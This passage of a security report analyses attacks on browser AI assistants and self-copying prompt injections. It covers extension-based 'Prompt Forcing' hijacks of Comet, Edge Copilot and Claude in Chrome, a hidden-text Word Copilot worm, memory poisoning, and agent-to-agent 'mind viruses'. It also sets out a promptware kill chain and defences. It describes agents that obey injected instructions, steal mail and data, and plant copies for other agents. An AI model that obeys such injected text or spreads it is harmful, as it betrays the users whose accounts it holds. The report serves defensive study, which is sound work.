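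| Copilot in Edge | A prompt inserted while the agent changed modes | Control of the agent | $5,000 | Edge 150.0.4078.48, 2 July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | A variant of the same technique | Control of the agent | $900 | No CVE, repair unconfirmed |
| Claude in Chrome | A trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel | Control of the agent | $600 | No CVE, repair unconfirmed |

The consulting firm Ankura (2026) says in its security bulletin that the vendors have patched the flaws. Users can check this against a version number for Chrome and Edge, but the bulletin gives no version numbers for the other three products. The Hacker News notes that the findings about those three rest on Forever Security's own account. Nobody has reported a real attack using any of the five methods.

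Forever Security lists all five attacks as needing no clicks, but The Hacker News mentions a single click, and Unit 42's original attack on Chrome began only when the user opened the panel. The difference matters little in practice, because people who use an assistant will eventually open it.

The bounties are a poor measure of the danger. Loupia suggests that vendors pay more for flaws that expose files or the camera, which fits the payments for Chrome and Comet. But Forever Security lists the same capabilities for Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, and Microsoft paid more than eight times as much as Anthropic. The companies probably just pay on different scales.

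Severity scores are also inconsistent. The Edge flaw, which let an extension give Copilot any prompt the attacker chose, scored 4.2. Manifold scored its forged-click attack on Claude in Chrome as high as 9.6, although the attacker could choose only from nine fixed tasks. A company that used these scores to decide what to fix first would address the weaker attack first.

### Comet and its embedded extensions

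The researchers considered Comet the worst case. Perplexity built its agent as an extension that ships with the browser, so its design is closer to Claude in Chrome than to Gemini's panel. Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) reports that the extension accepted commands from several Perplexity addresses, including testing.perplexity.com, which had weaker protection than the main site.

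The test address normally redirected visitors to the main site, so an attacker had no open page to use there. Weizman's extension removed the redirect with a network rule, put its script on the test page, and sent the agent instructions from there. In one test, the agent opened the victim's mail, summarised the five latest messages and sent the summary to another address. LayerX had made Claude do much the same through ClaudeBleed.

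Anthropic had made a similar mistake before ShadowPrompt by letting its extension trust every subdomain of claude.ai. In both cases the vendor protected its main site reasonably well, but the attacker used a neglected address with the same authority. Removing such addresses from the list is easy, but ClaudeBleed showed that this leaves the main site open to other extensions.

Perplexity had given the hijacked agent more power than Claude in Chrome had. The agent could read any file on the computer, which an extension normally can't do by itself, and list the sites the user had visited.

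Comet's embedded extensions had already caused a dispute. In November 2025 the browser security firm SquareX reported that Comet came with two, one for analytics and one for the agent, and that neither appeared in its list of installed extensions. The agent extension could start programs on the computer through an interface for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. In SquareX's demonstration, a malicious extension imitated the analytics extension and put a script on a Perplexity page, and the script made the agent extension run ransomware.

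Perplexity rejected the report. It said a user would have to turn on developer mode and load the malicious extension by hand, and that Comet asks for consent before adding a local MCP connection. SquareX later reported that an update to Comet had disabled the interface.

Perplexity's first objection is a fair criticism of the demonstration, because few people load extensions from a folder, but it does not show that the design was safe. The agent extension accepted commands from Perplexity's web pages, so anyone who could get a script onto one of those pages by another method could have tried the same attack. Weizman later found such a method, which needed only two common permissions. He used it to read files, and the accounts of his work do not mention the MCP interface.

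### Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome

Copilot's agent in Edge has two modes, Think and Do, and Weizman had to get around the separation between them. According to Хакер, he found a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the exact order of two nearly simultaneous events. His extension inserted a prompt as the agent changed modes, then restored the agent's ability to act. The agent carried out the prompt even though it had arrived when Edge was not prepared for it.

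Separating thinking from acting is sensible because a hostile prompt does less harm if the agent that receives it can only write an answer. But the separation works only if a prompt stays in the mode where it arrived. Edge apparently let the prompt carry over when the mode changed, somewhat as Claude in Chrome had let one general statement of consent cover any later action.

The accounts of the attack on Claude in Chrome are less detailed and partly conflict. Ankura says that the attacker used a trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to Claude's side panel. Loupia describes a marketing page in the attack on Edge instead, though both products may have had one. Loupia also writes that all five attacks relied on addresses left over from the vendors' internal testing. That can't be right for the attack on Chrome itself, in which the extension altered the live Gemini app.

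If Ankura's account is correct, the marketing page was a second route for the kind of message that ClaudeBleed exploited. Ankura does not say which version Weizman tested, so it is unclear whether this route still accepted free-form prompts after May, when Anthropic limited scripts on claude.ai to nine tasks.

On both Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, Loupia reports, the attacker could send out the user's emails and whatever else the agent displayed.

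### Prompt Forcing

Weizman calls this way of controlling an agent Prompt Forcing. A script on the trusted page gives the agent a complete prompt, and the agent treats it as a legitimate request, so the attacker does not rely on the agent reading a hidden instruction. Ankura adds that the script can send follow-up instructions, so an attacker can respond if the agent stops or asks a question.

An attacker who puts instructions in a web page has to persuade the model to follow them. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Bargury of Zenity prefers the word "persuasion" to "injection". A prompt that an extension forces into the assistant needs no disguise, because it arrives through the same channel as the user's own requests.

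The name is new, but ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed worked in the same way, as did LayerX's attack, which typed into chatbots' prompt boxes. All are prompt injection in the broad sense, but a separate term helps in deciding who should repair the flaw, because the repair belongs in the code around the model, not in the model's training.

"Forcing" overstates the attacker's control, however. The attacker can be sure that the prompt arrives, but the model may still refuse it or hesitate, as Claude did in Weizman's test of Dispatch.

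Glic Jack relied even less on the model, because the attacker's code commanded the browser directly. The extension could take a screenshot of an open inbox, but it had no agent to find the right message, write a summary and send it. On Comet, Weizman could use both the agent and the browser functions, which helps explain why that attack was the most serious.

Хакер suggests that security software may struggle to detect BragJack, because the browser's own assistant does the damage. The extension must still contain network rules and a script aimed at the assistant's website, although Loupia says the attacks use no malicious code and are invisible to traditional tools. A rule that cancels the redirect on a Perplexity test site has few innocent uses, so a store reviewer looking for such rules would have a good chance of finding it. The agent's later behaviour is much harder to judge, since many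 users ask it to read and send email. Ankura recommends that companies record agents' activity separately.

### Built-in assistants and assistant extensions compared

A browser's maker can enforce boundaries that an extension's maker cannot. Google can tell Chrome to ignore every extension's scripts and network rules inside the Gemini panel. It could also ship the Gemini app with the browser, so that no website would control the panel's functions. Anthropic has neither option on claude.ai, which Chrome treats like any other website. If a user lets another extension change pages there, Anthropic can't overrule that decision and can only limit what its own extension accepts from the site.

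Chrome keeps other extensions out of Claude's side panel and service worker, but the connection between these parts and the website was the weak point.

A browser maker can also separate the agent from the user's normal browsing. According to Wiz's year-end review of agentic browsers, Brave runs its agent in an isolated profile by default, with its own cookies and storage. The agent starts without the user's logins, so an attacker who controls it has fewer accounts to abuse. An assistant extension runs in the profile where the user installed it and can't isolate itself this way. The user would have to set up a second profile and log in only to the accounts that the assistant needs.

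Opera Neon divides the agent's work into "Tasks", which Wiz describes as self-contained mini-browsers, and blocks high-risk pages such as banking sites by default. BragJack could still access email in Neon. Separating tasks may keep one project from interfering with another, but it does little to protect an account that the hijacked task can use.

Building an assistant into the browser gives the browser maker more control, but also more risk if the boundary fails. An extension can use only the functions that Chrome offers to extensions, while Gemini's panel also had access to local files and the camera. Such access also makes hostile text more dangerous. At Black Hat, Bargury showed a calendar invitation taking over a computer through Comet in about five seconds. SC Media says this was possible because Comet could read and write local files. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw.

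But a built-in assistant doesn't always have more power than an extension. In Forever Security's tests, the attacker gained the same kind of control in Edge as in Claude in Chrome, and gained no access to files in either. Claude in Chrome can connect to programs on the computer through "nativeMessaging", so a flaw in the extension could let an attacker reach outside the browser too, depending on what those programs accept.

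A flaw in a built-in assistant can affect everyone whose browser includes the assistant, even people who never asked for one, while a flaw in an extension affects only people who installed it. The browser's maker can fix every copy with one update, but that doesn't necessarily help users of related browsers. Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon all use Chromium, but each company built its own connection between its website and its agent, and made its own mistakes. Google's fix in January therefore did not remove the race condition that Microsoft repaired in July or Comet's trust in a test site.

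It is unclear whether makers of built-in assistants repair flaws faster than makers of assistants that run as extensions. Google took 75 days to fix Glic Jack, while Anthropic released its first ShadowPrompt fix after 20. But The Hacker News found that Anthropic had not changed the code that accepted a forged click 71 days after LayerX reported ClaudeBleed. SC Media reports that Google was the only one of the five companies whose products Zenity attacked to patch every flaw, and that Zenity could not make Gemini interfere with local files. However, Zenity tested hostile text, and Glic Jack had given an extension access to local files without any.

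## Whether an injected instruction can spread from one assistant to another

Nearly all the attacks described so far stop at one assistant. The attacker plants some text or forges a request, an assistant carries it out, and the attacker has to start again to reach the next victim. A computer worm saves its author this work, because each infected machine infects others. An injected instruction would have to pass through four steps to spread in the same way:

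1. An assistant reads the instruction.
2. The assistant obeys it.
3. The assistant writes the instruction in a place where a second assistant will read it.
4. The second assistant obeys the copy, including the part that tells it to write further copies.

An injected instruction spreads when one assistant passes it to another. A hostile web page can harm thousands of people without any assistant copying its instruction, but it reaches only those who visit it. If two assistants read the same hostile page, the instruction has not spread between them, because each received it from the page. An instruction also hasn't spread if an assistant stores it and obeys it again a week later, although storage gives it more chances to spread.

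### Where one assistant can leave text for another

Browser assistants belonging to different people don't normally talk to each other, so a copied instruction has to travel through something they both read. A browser offers five such places:

- Page text includes comments, product reviews and social media posts. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), instructions in these fields work against assistants that read the DOM, assistants that use screenshots, and assistants that combine the two.
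- Email reaches an assistant from anyone who knows the address, and many assistants can also send it.
- Documents pass between colleagues, who may each ask an assistant to summarise or edit them.
- Stored memory consists of notes that an assistant keeps between conversations. It usually belongs to one user, so it mainly helps an instruction to last.
- Connected tools include outside services and files of instructions that many people attach to their assistants.

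In a 2025 demonstration by Brave, researchers made the browser assistant Comet post a victim's email address and one-time password in a public Reddit reply, where other people's assistants could have read it. The reply contained no instructions, so it could not have spread the attack to them.

### The nearest browser case

A limited search of published research and security news found no demonstration of the whole chain between two browser assistants, though one may exist. The closest case found was Zenity's attack on Atlas, in which a web page made the assistant message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts.

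Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that the message asked each contact to sign up for the same newsletter. The original victim had given Atlas that task, and the sign-up page contained the hidden instructions. If a contact had also given the task to Atlas, a second assistant would have read the page and could have messaged a new set of people.

Zenity therefore showed an assistant reading an instruction, obeying it and sending out an invitation to the page that contained it. For the attack to spread further, a contact had to believe the message and ask an assistant to sign up instead of doing it by hand. Gulf News writes that the behaviour spread from the user to their contacts, but describes no contact whose assistant obeyed. Unlike a worm that carries its own instructions, the attack also relied on one page that the messages led back to, so taking down that page would have ended it.

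In Zenity's Amazon test, Atlas got the shopping assistant Rufus to complete a purchase. Rufus complied because the request looked like an ordinary order from a logged-in customer. This made Rufus a confused deputy, but it received no injected prompt and so had none to pass on.

### Plugins and tools inside one assistant

Researchers first studied this kind of spread between the parts of a single assistant. ChatGPT's plugins were add-ons that connected it to outside services. In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page read through one plugin could make ChatGPT call another plugin that had access to private data. The same year, Umar Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner systematically described how plugins, users and the platform could attack one another.

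OpenAI later withdrew plugins, but the tools that replaced them have the same weakness. *Les Dissonances*, a 2025 study of tools for AI agents, describes malicious tools that collect data intended for other tools or corrupt those tools' results. The security firm Invariant Labs found that when tools are connected through MCP, a tool's description on one server could change how an assistant used a tool from another server that the user trusted.

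All of these attacks work because the descriptions and results of every tool enter the same context. They show that text from one source can direct an assistant's actions elsewhere, and the attacks on Comet and Claude in Chrome have since confirmed this in browsers. The tool attacks do not show a second assistant following an injected instruction.

A tool can connect two assistants when both users install it. This is a particular risk with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an assistant a specialised task. People often download them from public collections. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) hid harmful instructions in otherwise legitimate skills and gave them to coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Their benchmark pairs 71 injections with realistic tasks to make 202 test cases. The most vulnerable agents carried out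 up to 80% of the attacks, which included stealing data and encrypting files as ransomware does.

Training a model to ignore commands in outside text helps little here, because a skill consists entirely of commands that the user wants the assistant to follow. In one example, a skill for making presentations includes an instruction to upload a backup after every change. Whether this is theft depends on who owns the server. Schmotz and colleagues therefore also tested agents after explicitly stating in the system prompt that such uploads broke company rules.

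Their results show how readily an agent follows instructions in a shared file. However, a person still has to install the file, and the agents worked on code rather than in a browser.

### Morris II and Prompt Infection

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, the best-known early demonstration of a complete chain, and named it after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* describes their attack on email assistants that search old messages for material before writing a reply.

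The attacker sends an email with a prompt that makes the model repeat it in its output. The victim's assistant stores the email. When the victim later replies to someone, the assistant retrieves the attacker's email and includes the prompt in the reply. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the cycle repeats. In tests with Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and the open model LLaVA, this worm also extracted credit card and social security numbers.

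Morris II covers all four steps, including whether the next assistant obeys the instruction. But the researchers worked in a controlled environment and did not test a publicly available email assistant, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. The models they used are also several generations old. For browsers, Morris II shows that email can carry a self-copying prompt when assistants reply automatically. If a browser assistant showed users each message before sending it, they could notice the extra text.

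Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's Prompt Infection, also from 2024, spread between agents that work together in one system. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes how one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to the next in its ordinary messages. This is weaker evidence about browsers, because those agents receive each other's output by design, while two people's browser assistants would first need a shared email, page or document to carry the instruction.

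### A self-copying prompt in Word

In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a self-copying attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains that the attacker hides instructions in a document as small white text on a white background. Word removes the formatting before passing the document to the model, so Copilot receives text that the user can't see.

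When the victim uses the document as source material for a new report, the instructions make Copilot halve the report's figures. They also make it copy the hidden text, disguised as a rule for tracking sources, into the report. The new report can then infect whatever Copilot drafts from it, even after the original file is gone. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the victim doesn't always have to attach the infected document, because Copilot may find it while searching the victim's OneDrive for relevant material.

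Måløy reported the flaw to Microsoft on 6 March. In early April a new version of Copilot's editing feature blocked his original prompt, but a reworded one worked. On 14 July Microsoft moved the product to a newer model, GPT-5.5. By the next day, Måløy had the attack working again on GPT-5.6.

Willison (2026) writes that hidden white text is familiar, for example in job applications, but that this was the first he had seen that was designed to copy itself. "Worm" is a reasonable name, though it suggests faster spread than Måløy demonstrated, since each new infection requires somebody to use Copilot with an infected file. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) reports that opening or sharing the file was not shown to be enough, and found no public evidence of attacks on real organisations.

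The published write-ups describe the prompt passing from document to document. They do not specify whether a test included two people with separate accounts, but the mechanism does not require the same person to make the next document. A colleague who drafts from the infected report gives their own Copilot the same hidden text.

This is the strongest evidence that documents could carry an instruction between browser assistants, many of which can read a shared document and write a new one. However, Word strips out formatting, and browser assistants may not. An assistant that works from screenshots, for example, would have trouble reading white text on a white background.

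### Instructions that stay in memory

A stored instruction can remain inactive until the assistant is able to pass it on. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens once an attacker has altered a web agent's memory. They used two open-source agents, Browser-use and Agent-E, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and inserted false steps directly into the agent's stored history or plan. The attacker's goal was to make the agent send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site during 45 ordinary web tasks.

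Both agents put markers around outside text and had a warning in the system prompt, which had sharply reduced injection through web pages. Altering the agent's memory still worked in 46% of attempts against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use. The most effective false steps led gradually from the user's task to the theft. For example, a search for a recipe might be followed by a search for nearby restaurants, which gives the agent a reason to look up the user's address. Against Browser-use, steps unrelated to the task worked in only 19% of attempts.

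Patlan and colleagues name compromised browser extensions as one way to reach memory stored on the user's computer, but they did not test an extension. Their results show that web agents follow false steps in corrupted memory, at least with a 2024 model. These results do not cover how the false steps would get into the memory.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, tested attacks in which the attacker could not edit the agent's memory and had to get the agent to save the injected text during normal use. The researchers ended the session, deleted the conversation, and started a new session with a harmless request from the user. They ran 486 such cases with five models, in simulated shopping, travel and finance systems.

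| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent saves the attacker's text | 77.4% of attempts |
| The saved text enters a later session | 86.3% of saved texts |
| The text changes what the agent does | 64.6% of texts that re-entered |
| The whole attack | 41.9% of attempts |

Multiplying the three stage averages gives 43.2%, slightly more than 41.9%, because a product of averages generally differs from an average of products.

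Text in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session always came back, while text that the agent had to look up came back only about half the time. The success rate also depended on the attacker's aim. It was 73.6% for planting false facts, 35.5% for causing unwanted actions, and 6.8% for changing preferences.

This seems to contradict Patlan and colleagues, who found opinions far easier to manipulate than facts. The tests probably measured different things. Patlan and colleagues tried to make an agent deny general knowledge, such as which country has the largest population. The newer study used false facts as premises for the agent's task, and a model has less reason to doubt those. The preference attacks in the newer study had to override criteria the agent already had for choosing.

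Xie and colleagues also tested four publicly available filters for hostile prompts. The filters caught between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when it returned. These are separate detection programs, some very small, so the results are weak evidence about the safeguards in a commercial browser assistant.

Commercial assistants have had this kind of flaw as well. Måløy found that a web page could use Copilot's "Summarise" feature to save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the user's web and work sessions until the user deleted it. iTnews reports that Microsoft has fixed this for all customers. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another chain of flaws in Microsoft's assistants, also since patched, that combined lasting memory with data theft. Microsoft also found links that planted product recommendations, which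 shows that companies, and not only researchers, try to write to assistants' memories.

The text stayed with one user in all these cases. They show that in browsers, an instruction can outlast the page it came from, but it could reach other people only if the assistant wrote it into an email, a document or a post.

### Agents that infect other agents

The most complete recent experiments involve OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that keeps its instructions in text files. OpenClaw agents often share chat channels, so they read one another's messages.

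*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a cycle that uses these agents' regular background checks. An agent reads hostile text in a channel and saves some version of it in the file where it tracks its tasks. At the next scheduled check, the agent loads that file without any action by the user or the attacker. If the agent then posts to a shared channel, other agents may read the post and save it in turn, so the infected agent does not have to choose a target.

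In *AgentWorm* (2026), the hostile text copies itself into the part of the instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session. It also installs a general rule elsewhere to add the hostile text to ordinary replies. The attacker can spread the text itself, a link to it, or a recommendation for a malicious skill. The last of these would exploit the weakness that Schmotz and colleagues measured.

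Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL studied how such instructions, which they call "mind viruses", fare over many generations. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) summarises the work, which the researchers stress took place only in the laboratory. They used a simulated team of six coding agents and a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw. Some of the instructions promoted a belief, such as the superiority of AI, while others called for actions, such as advertising a cryptocurrency or deleting files.

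Of the attempts to pass on an instruction, 88% went through SOUL.md, a file the system automatically adds to the agent's prompt. The next agent became infected in 55% of those cases. The researchers also passed instructions along a chain of 20 agents, deleting everything except SOUL.md after each one. All four action-based instructions reached the end of the chain, and some had changed along the way into versions that infected new agents more effectively than the originals.

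The more capable models were not reliably more resistant. GPT-5.4 ignored an ideological instruction in the coding team but was as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in the OpenClaw-style chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the instruction in its own file, deleted it and warned the other agent in the exchange. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were the easiest to infect. Agents with a queue of coding tasks spread the instructions less because they turned to their project files.

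One paragraph in the system prompt warning about mind viruses almost stopped the spread. Over 15 rounds of trying to get past it with Haiku 4.5, the researchers tested more than 150 versions, and none infected more than one agent in the chain. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model, and a determined attacker could try for longer.

These experiments show that current models can complete all four steps. This was easy with OpenClaw agents because they can rewrite the files that define their behaviour, and many of them act on a schedule with nobody watching. Browser assistants generally lack both features, though Claude in Chrome can run saved prompts on a schedule.

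### The promptware kill chain

Security analysts often divide an attack into stages, called a kill chain, because a defender who stops one stage may stop the attack. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, do this for prompt injection. They argue that many injections now behave like malware, for which they propose the name "promptware", and distinguish seven stages:

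1. Initial access: hostile text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out which files, accounts and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text remains in memory or in a document that the assistant will read again.
5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
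6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other assistants, users, programs or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the assistant steals data, spends money or does whatever else the attacker wanted.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and none had more than five stages. Later attacks tended to have more stages, however. None of the three from 2023 had four or more, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. Lateral movement appeared in none of the attacks from 2023, three of those from 2024 and eight of those since.

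These numbers do not show that real attacks have grown longer at the same rate. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to demonstrate something more elaborate than last year's attack. Nassi, one of those colleagues, also worked on Morris II, which the group ranks among the attacks with the most stages.

Lateral movement also covers much more than spread between assistants. In four of the 11 cases, the assistant used its permissions to operate something else, such as another program on the same device. Only four involve instructions that copy themselves or pass from agent to agent: Morris II, Prompt Infection, AgentHopper and ZombieAgent. AgentHopper moved between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. ZombieAgent entered ChatGPT through an email or file, stayed in its memory and copied itself.

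Eight of the 36 cases concern browsers or AI search, and only one of those, IdentityMesh, included lateral movement. In that attack, a post on a GitHub project made Comet take data from Gmail and send phishing messages. The attack moved between websites through a single assistant, and Brodt and colleagues do not report a second assistant following the injected instruction.

### Estimating whether a chain would grow

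Whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease R. A simple estimate for assistants is

R = assistants exposed × chance of reading × chance of obeying × chance of rewriting

"Assistants exposed" is the number of assistants that could come across the copies left by one infected assistant. Each chance assumes the previous step has happened, so the last is the chance that an assistant also leaves a working copy where others will find it, once it has obeyed the instruction. Nobody has measured these numbers for browser assistants, and every input in the table is illustrative.

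| Assistants exposed | Chance of reading | Chance of obeying | Chance of rewriting | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

When R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average and the chain dies out. If one assistant is infected at the start, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, or 1 / (1 − R). An R of 0.75 leads to four infected assistants on average, including the original. With an R of 0.06, the average is about 1.06, so most chains never get past the first assistant.

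When R is 1.5, the tenth generation has about 58 new carriers on average, but any one chain can still fail early. If each of the 40 assistants is infected independently with probability 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 3.75%, the chain has about a 41% chance of dying out. An attacker can offset this risk by starting several chains.

A defence against spread therefore need not be perfect. Måløy argues that a model can't reliably screen hostile text, because it has to read the text to judge it and the text may influence the judgement. This is a strong argument against relying on a model to protect any one document. But halving the chance of obeying in the second row would lower R from 1.5 to 0.75 and end the growth, even though the attack would still work one time in eight.

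An instruction that assistants rarely obey can still keep spreading if it reaches enough of them. If the chance of obeying is 0.02 and the other two chances are unchanged, R passes 1 at 334 exposed assistants. An email to a few colleagues would not reach that many, but a popular discussion page or a document sent to a whole company might.

The average can also hide local outbreaks. Suppose the chance of obeying is 0.25 because a quarter of companies use an assistant that always obeys this instruction and the rest use one that never does. If 20 assistants are exposed inside each company, R is 3 in the vulnerable companies and 0 in the others. Something similar seems to have happened in the mind virus experiment. If every transfer had an independent 55% chance of success, an instruction would survive 20 transfers in a row about six times in a million. All four survived, so they must have worked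 much more reliably than the average in that test.

The estimate also leaves out that people who work together share many of the same contacts, so later copies of the instruction increasingly reach assistants that have already seen one. Nor does it account for a vendor's ability to change its assistant for every user at once. That would lower R everywhere, although Microsoft's experience with Word suggests that an attacker may need only a day to find new wording.

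### Which defences lower which factor

The number of assistants exposed depends on where an infected assistant can write. An assistant that can only draft text for its user exposes no others until the user sends the text, while one that can post publicly or message every contact may expose hundreds. Limiting the number of recipients would have helped against the WhatsApp attack, as would keeping the assistant in a separate profile without the user's logins.

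Vendors can make an assistant less likely to read an injected instruction by removing text that people can't see before passing the rest to the model. This would stop Måløy's white text, but not an instruction that looks like a normal sentence. For stored memory, Xie and colleagues found that loading notes only when the task needs them roughly halved the share of injected instructions that came back.

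Training, detectors and warnings in the system prompt make an assistant less likely to obey an injected instruction. Attacks on browser assistants succeed from well under 1% to about 30% of the time, depending on the model and its safeguards, so the chance of obeying may vary more than any other factor. Attackers can also test it most easily, by trying different wordings on their own copy of the assistant.

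Requiring the user's approval before the assistant sends a message or saves a memory can lower the chance that it copies an injected instruction into either. This only works if the user can see the copied instruction, and someone approving a Word report would not notice white text at the bottom. A program can instead compare what the assistant reads with what it writes and block long passages that appear in both. Brodt and colleagues consider this easy to add but hard to maintain, because attackers will vary the copies. It would also raise false alarms, since people often ask assistants to quote an email or reuse part of a document.

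## Checking who is asking: defences between extensions

An assistant extension that accepts outside requests needs a way to check that the user made them. In the attacks on Claude in Chrome, the request came from a neglected subdomain, another extension's script on claude.ai, or a click generated by a script. Developers can check for each of these, and users and companies can keep other extensions away from the assistant. Most of these measures don't protect against hostile text on a page the user asked the assistant to read.

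### Rules about addresses and extension identifiers

An exact-origin rule compares the address that the browser attaches to a message with a short list of complete addresses. Such a rule would have stopped ShadowPrompt, and Anthropic added one in its January fix. Chrome does not encourage developers to use these rules, and the sample manifest in Google's reference page for "externally_connectable" allows every subdomain of google.com to connect. Allowing every subdomain is reasonable only if a company protects them all equally well, which neither Anthropic nor Perplexity did.

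After BragJack, Ankura recommended strict origin validation. This would have removed Comet's test site from the list of trusted senders, but it would have left the main site open to other extensions, as ClaudeBleed showed.

LayerX recommends that the assistant's manifest list trusted extension identifiers instead of websites. Web pages then can't use the channel, which closes the route ClaudeBleed uses. The assistant still has to trust the listed extensions. One of them could become malicious through an update, or pass on a request from an unknown sender without checking it, and its identifier would still be correct.

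The vendor's own website also loses the channel. If the vendor still wants a button there that starts a demonstration, the extension needs a content script that watches the page for a click. Firefox developers already have to work this way. Manifold's forged click went through such a script in Claude in Chrome. Moving requests from messages to the DOM may make things worse, because even an ordinary content script in its isolated world can change the DOM.

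A fixed task list limits what a sender can request but does not check who the sender is, so it is only as safe as the most harmful task on it. A cautious list would contain tasks that read something and display the result in the side panel, and leave out tasks that send, delete or change anything. It would exclude at least three of Claude's nine tasks.

### Clicks that the browser marks as genuine

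Manifold's proposed fix would make Claude in Chrome ignore clicks that scripts produce. The browser marks these clicks by setting a value called isTrusted to false. The fix would keep other extensions out only if none of them can produce a click with isTrusted set to true.

Daniel (2023), in *Add support for emitting isTrusted=true events from the chrome extension content script*, asked Chromium's developers to let extensions' content scripts produce events marked as trusted. He was building an extension for people who control the browser without a mouse or keyboard, and websites mostly ignored its clicks. He had confirmed that clicks from scripts inserted by an extension always have isTrusted set to false. Dave Tapuska, replying from a Chromium address, pointed him to the debugger permission, which lets an extension inject input as if it came from the user's mouse. Daniel agreed that this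 produces genuine-looking clicks but found it unsuitable for his product because it opens a debugging session and interferes with the page's scripts.

An extension with the debugger permission can defeat Manifold's fix. It gains less from this than an extension confined to claude.ai would, because its user has already accepted a warning about all data on all websites. But legitimate extensions use the permission too. Claude in Chrome uses it to click buttons, and a user may have two assistants installed. Hostile text could in principle make one assistant click the other's start button, and the browser would mark the click as genuine. LayerX, Manifold and Weizman do not describe such an attack.

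Another participant in the thread, Billy Bradley, argued that browsers should mark all clicks from extensions as genuine, since a malicious content script can already record what the user types. Tapuska replied that this would require changing the DOM standard, and that a separate function requiring a permission would be better. The forged click on claude.ai supports Tapuska's position. An extension that can already read a page still shouldn't be able to send commands to a more powerful extension, and the marker is one of the few ways to tell a script from the user.

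The assistant's content script can run the check reliably, because other extensions can't change variables in its isolated world. If the page's own code runs the check, another extension's script in the main world can change that code or bypass it. Even in the content script, the check can't detect a disguised button.

### Can a token tell two scripts apart?

LayerX also proposes authentication tokens between the page and the extension, such as signed requests, but does not explain how the two would exchange them. Suppose that Anthropic's server gives the claude.ai page a secret, and that Claude in Chrome accepts only messages with proof that the sender has it. A neglected subdomain has a different origin and could not read the secret, so the token would stop ShadowPrompt.

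It would not stop ClaudeBleed, in which the attacker's script runs in the same main world as the page's own code. The result is the same wherever the vendor keeps the secret:

- If the secret is in the page's DOM or in a variable that other scripts can reach, the attacker's script reads it.
- If a function signs requests without revealing the secret, the attacker's script can call that function with its own prompt. If it can't reach the function, it can replace the one that sends the message and change the text before signing. Urban VPN replaced the page's network functions in much the same way.
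- If the server signs each request, the attacker's script can ask the server for a signature. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the server sees an ordinary logged-in session.
- If the assistant's content script keeps the secret in its isolated world, other extensions can't read it. But the page then has to ask the content script for approval through the shared DOM, and the attacker's script can ask in the same way.

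In each case the attacker ends up with a valid request. The token proves that the message came from claude.ai, which Chrome's label on the message already proves.

This agrees with what Google's Oliver Dunk told Skenderovic about messages from the main world. Dunk also said browser developers are discussing new functions for communication between the main world and isolated worlds. These would help against ClaudeBleed only if they identified the extension behind each message.

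Skenderovic's partial solution relies on timing. His extension runs its script at the start of each page, before the website's code, and his service worker accepts only one connection per page, so a malicious website connects too late. Dunk thought this would probably work in practice but did not know whether Chrome guarantees the order in which connections arrive. This defence is weaker against another extension, which can also ask Chrome to run its script at the start and may connect first.

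Skenderovic needed this protection because testers had made his service worker unresponsive by flooding it with large messages. Tokens would not have prevented that, since an extension has to receive a message before it can check the token.

Short-lived tokens could still reduce the exposure. If the server issued one only while a new user was going through the demonstration, a hostile extension would have minutes to act instead of months, provided it could not restart the demonstration. An attacker also could not record a message and resend it after the token expired.

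### Taking requests only in the extension's own panel

An extension can't tell scripts on a website apart, so a stronger design accepts no requests from websites. Instead, the user types in the side panel, which other extensions' content scripts can't access. This design would block ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and the forged click, and would stop the marketing page from passing prompts to Claude's panel.

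The vendor's website could still suggest a task by opening the panel with the task displayed. The user would have to press a button in the panel to start it. Some users would press it without reading, but the attacker could no longer start a task while nobody was at the computer.

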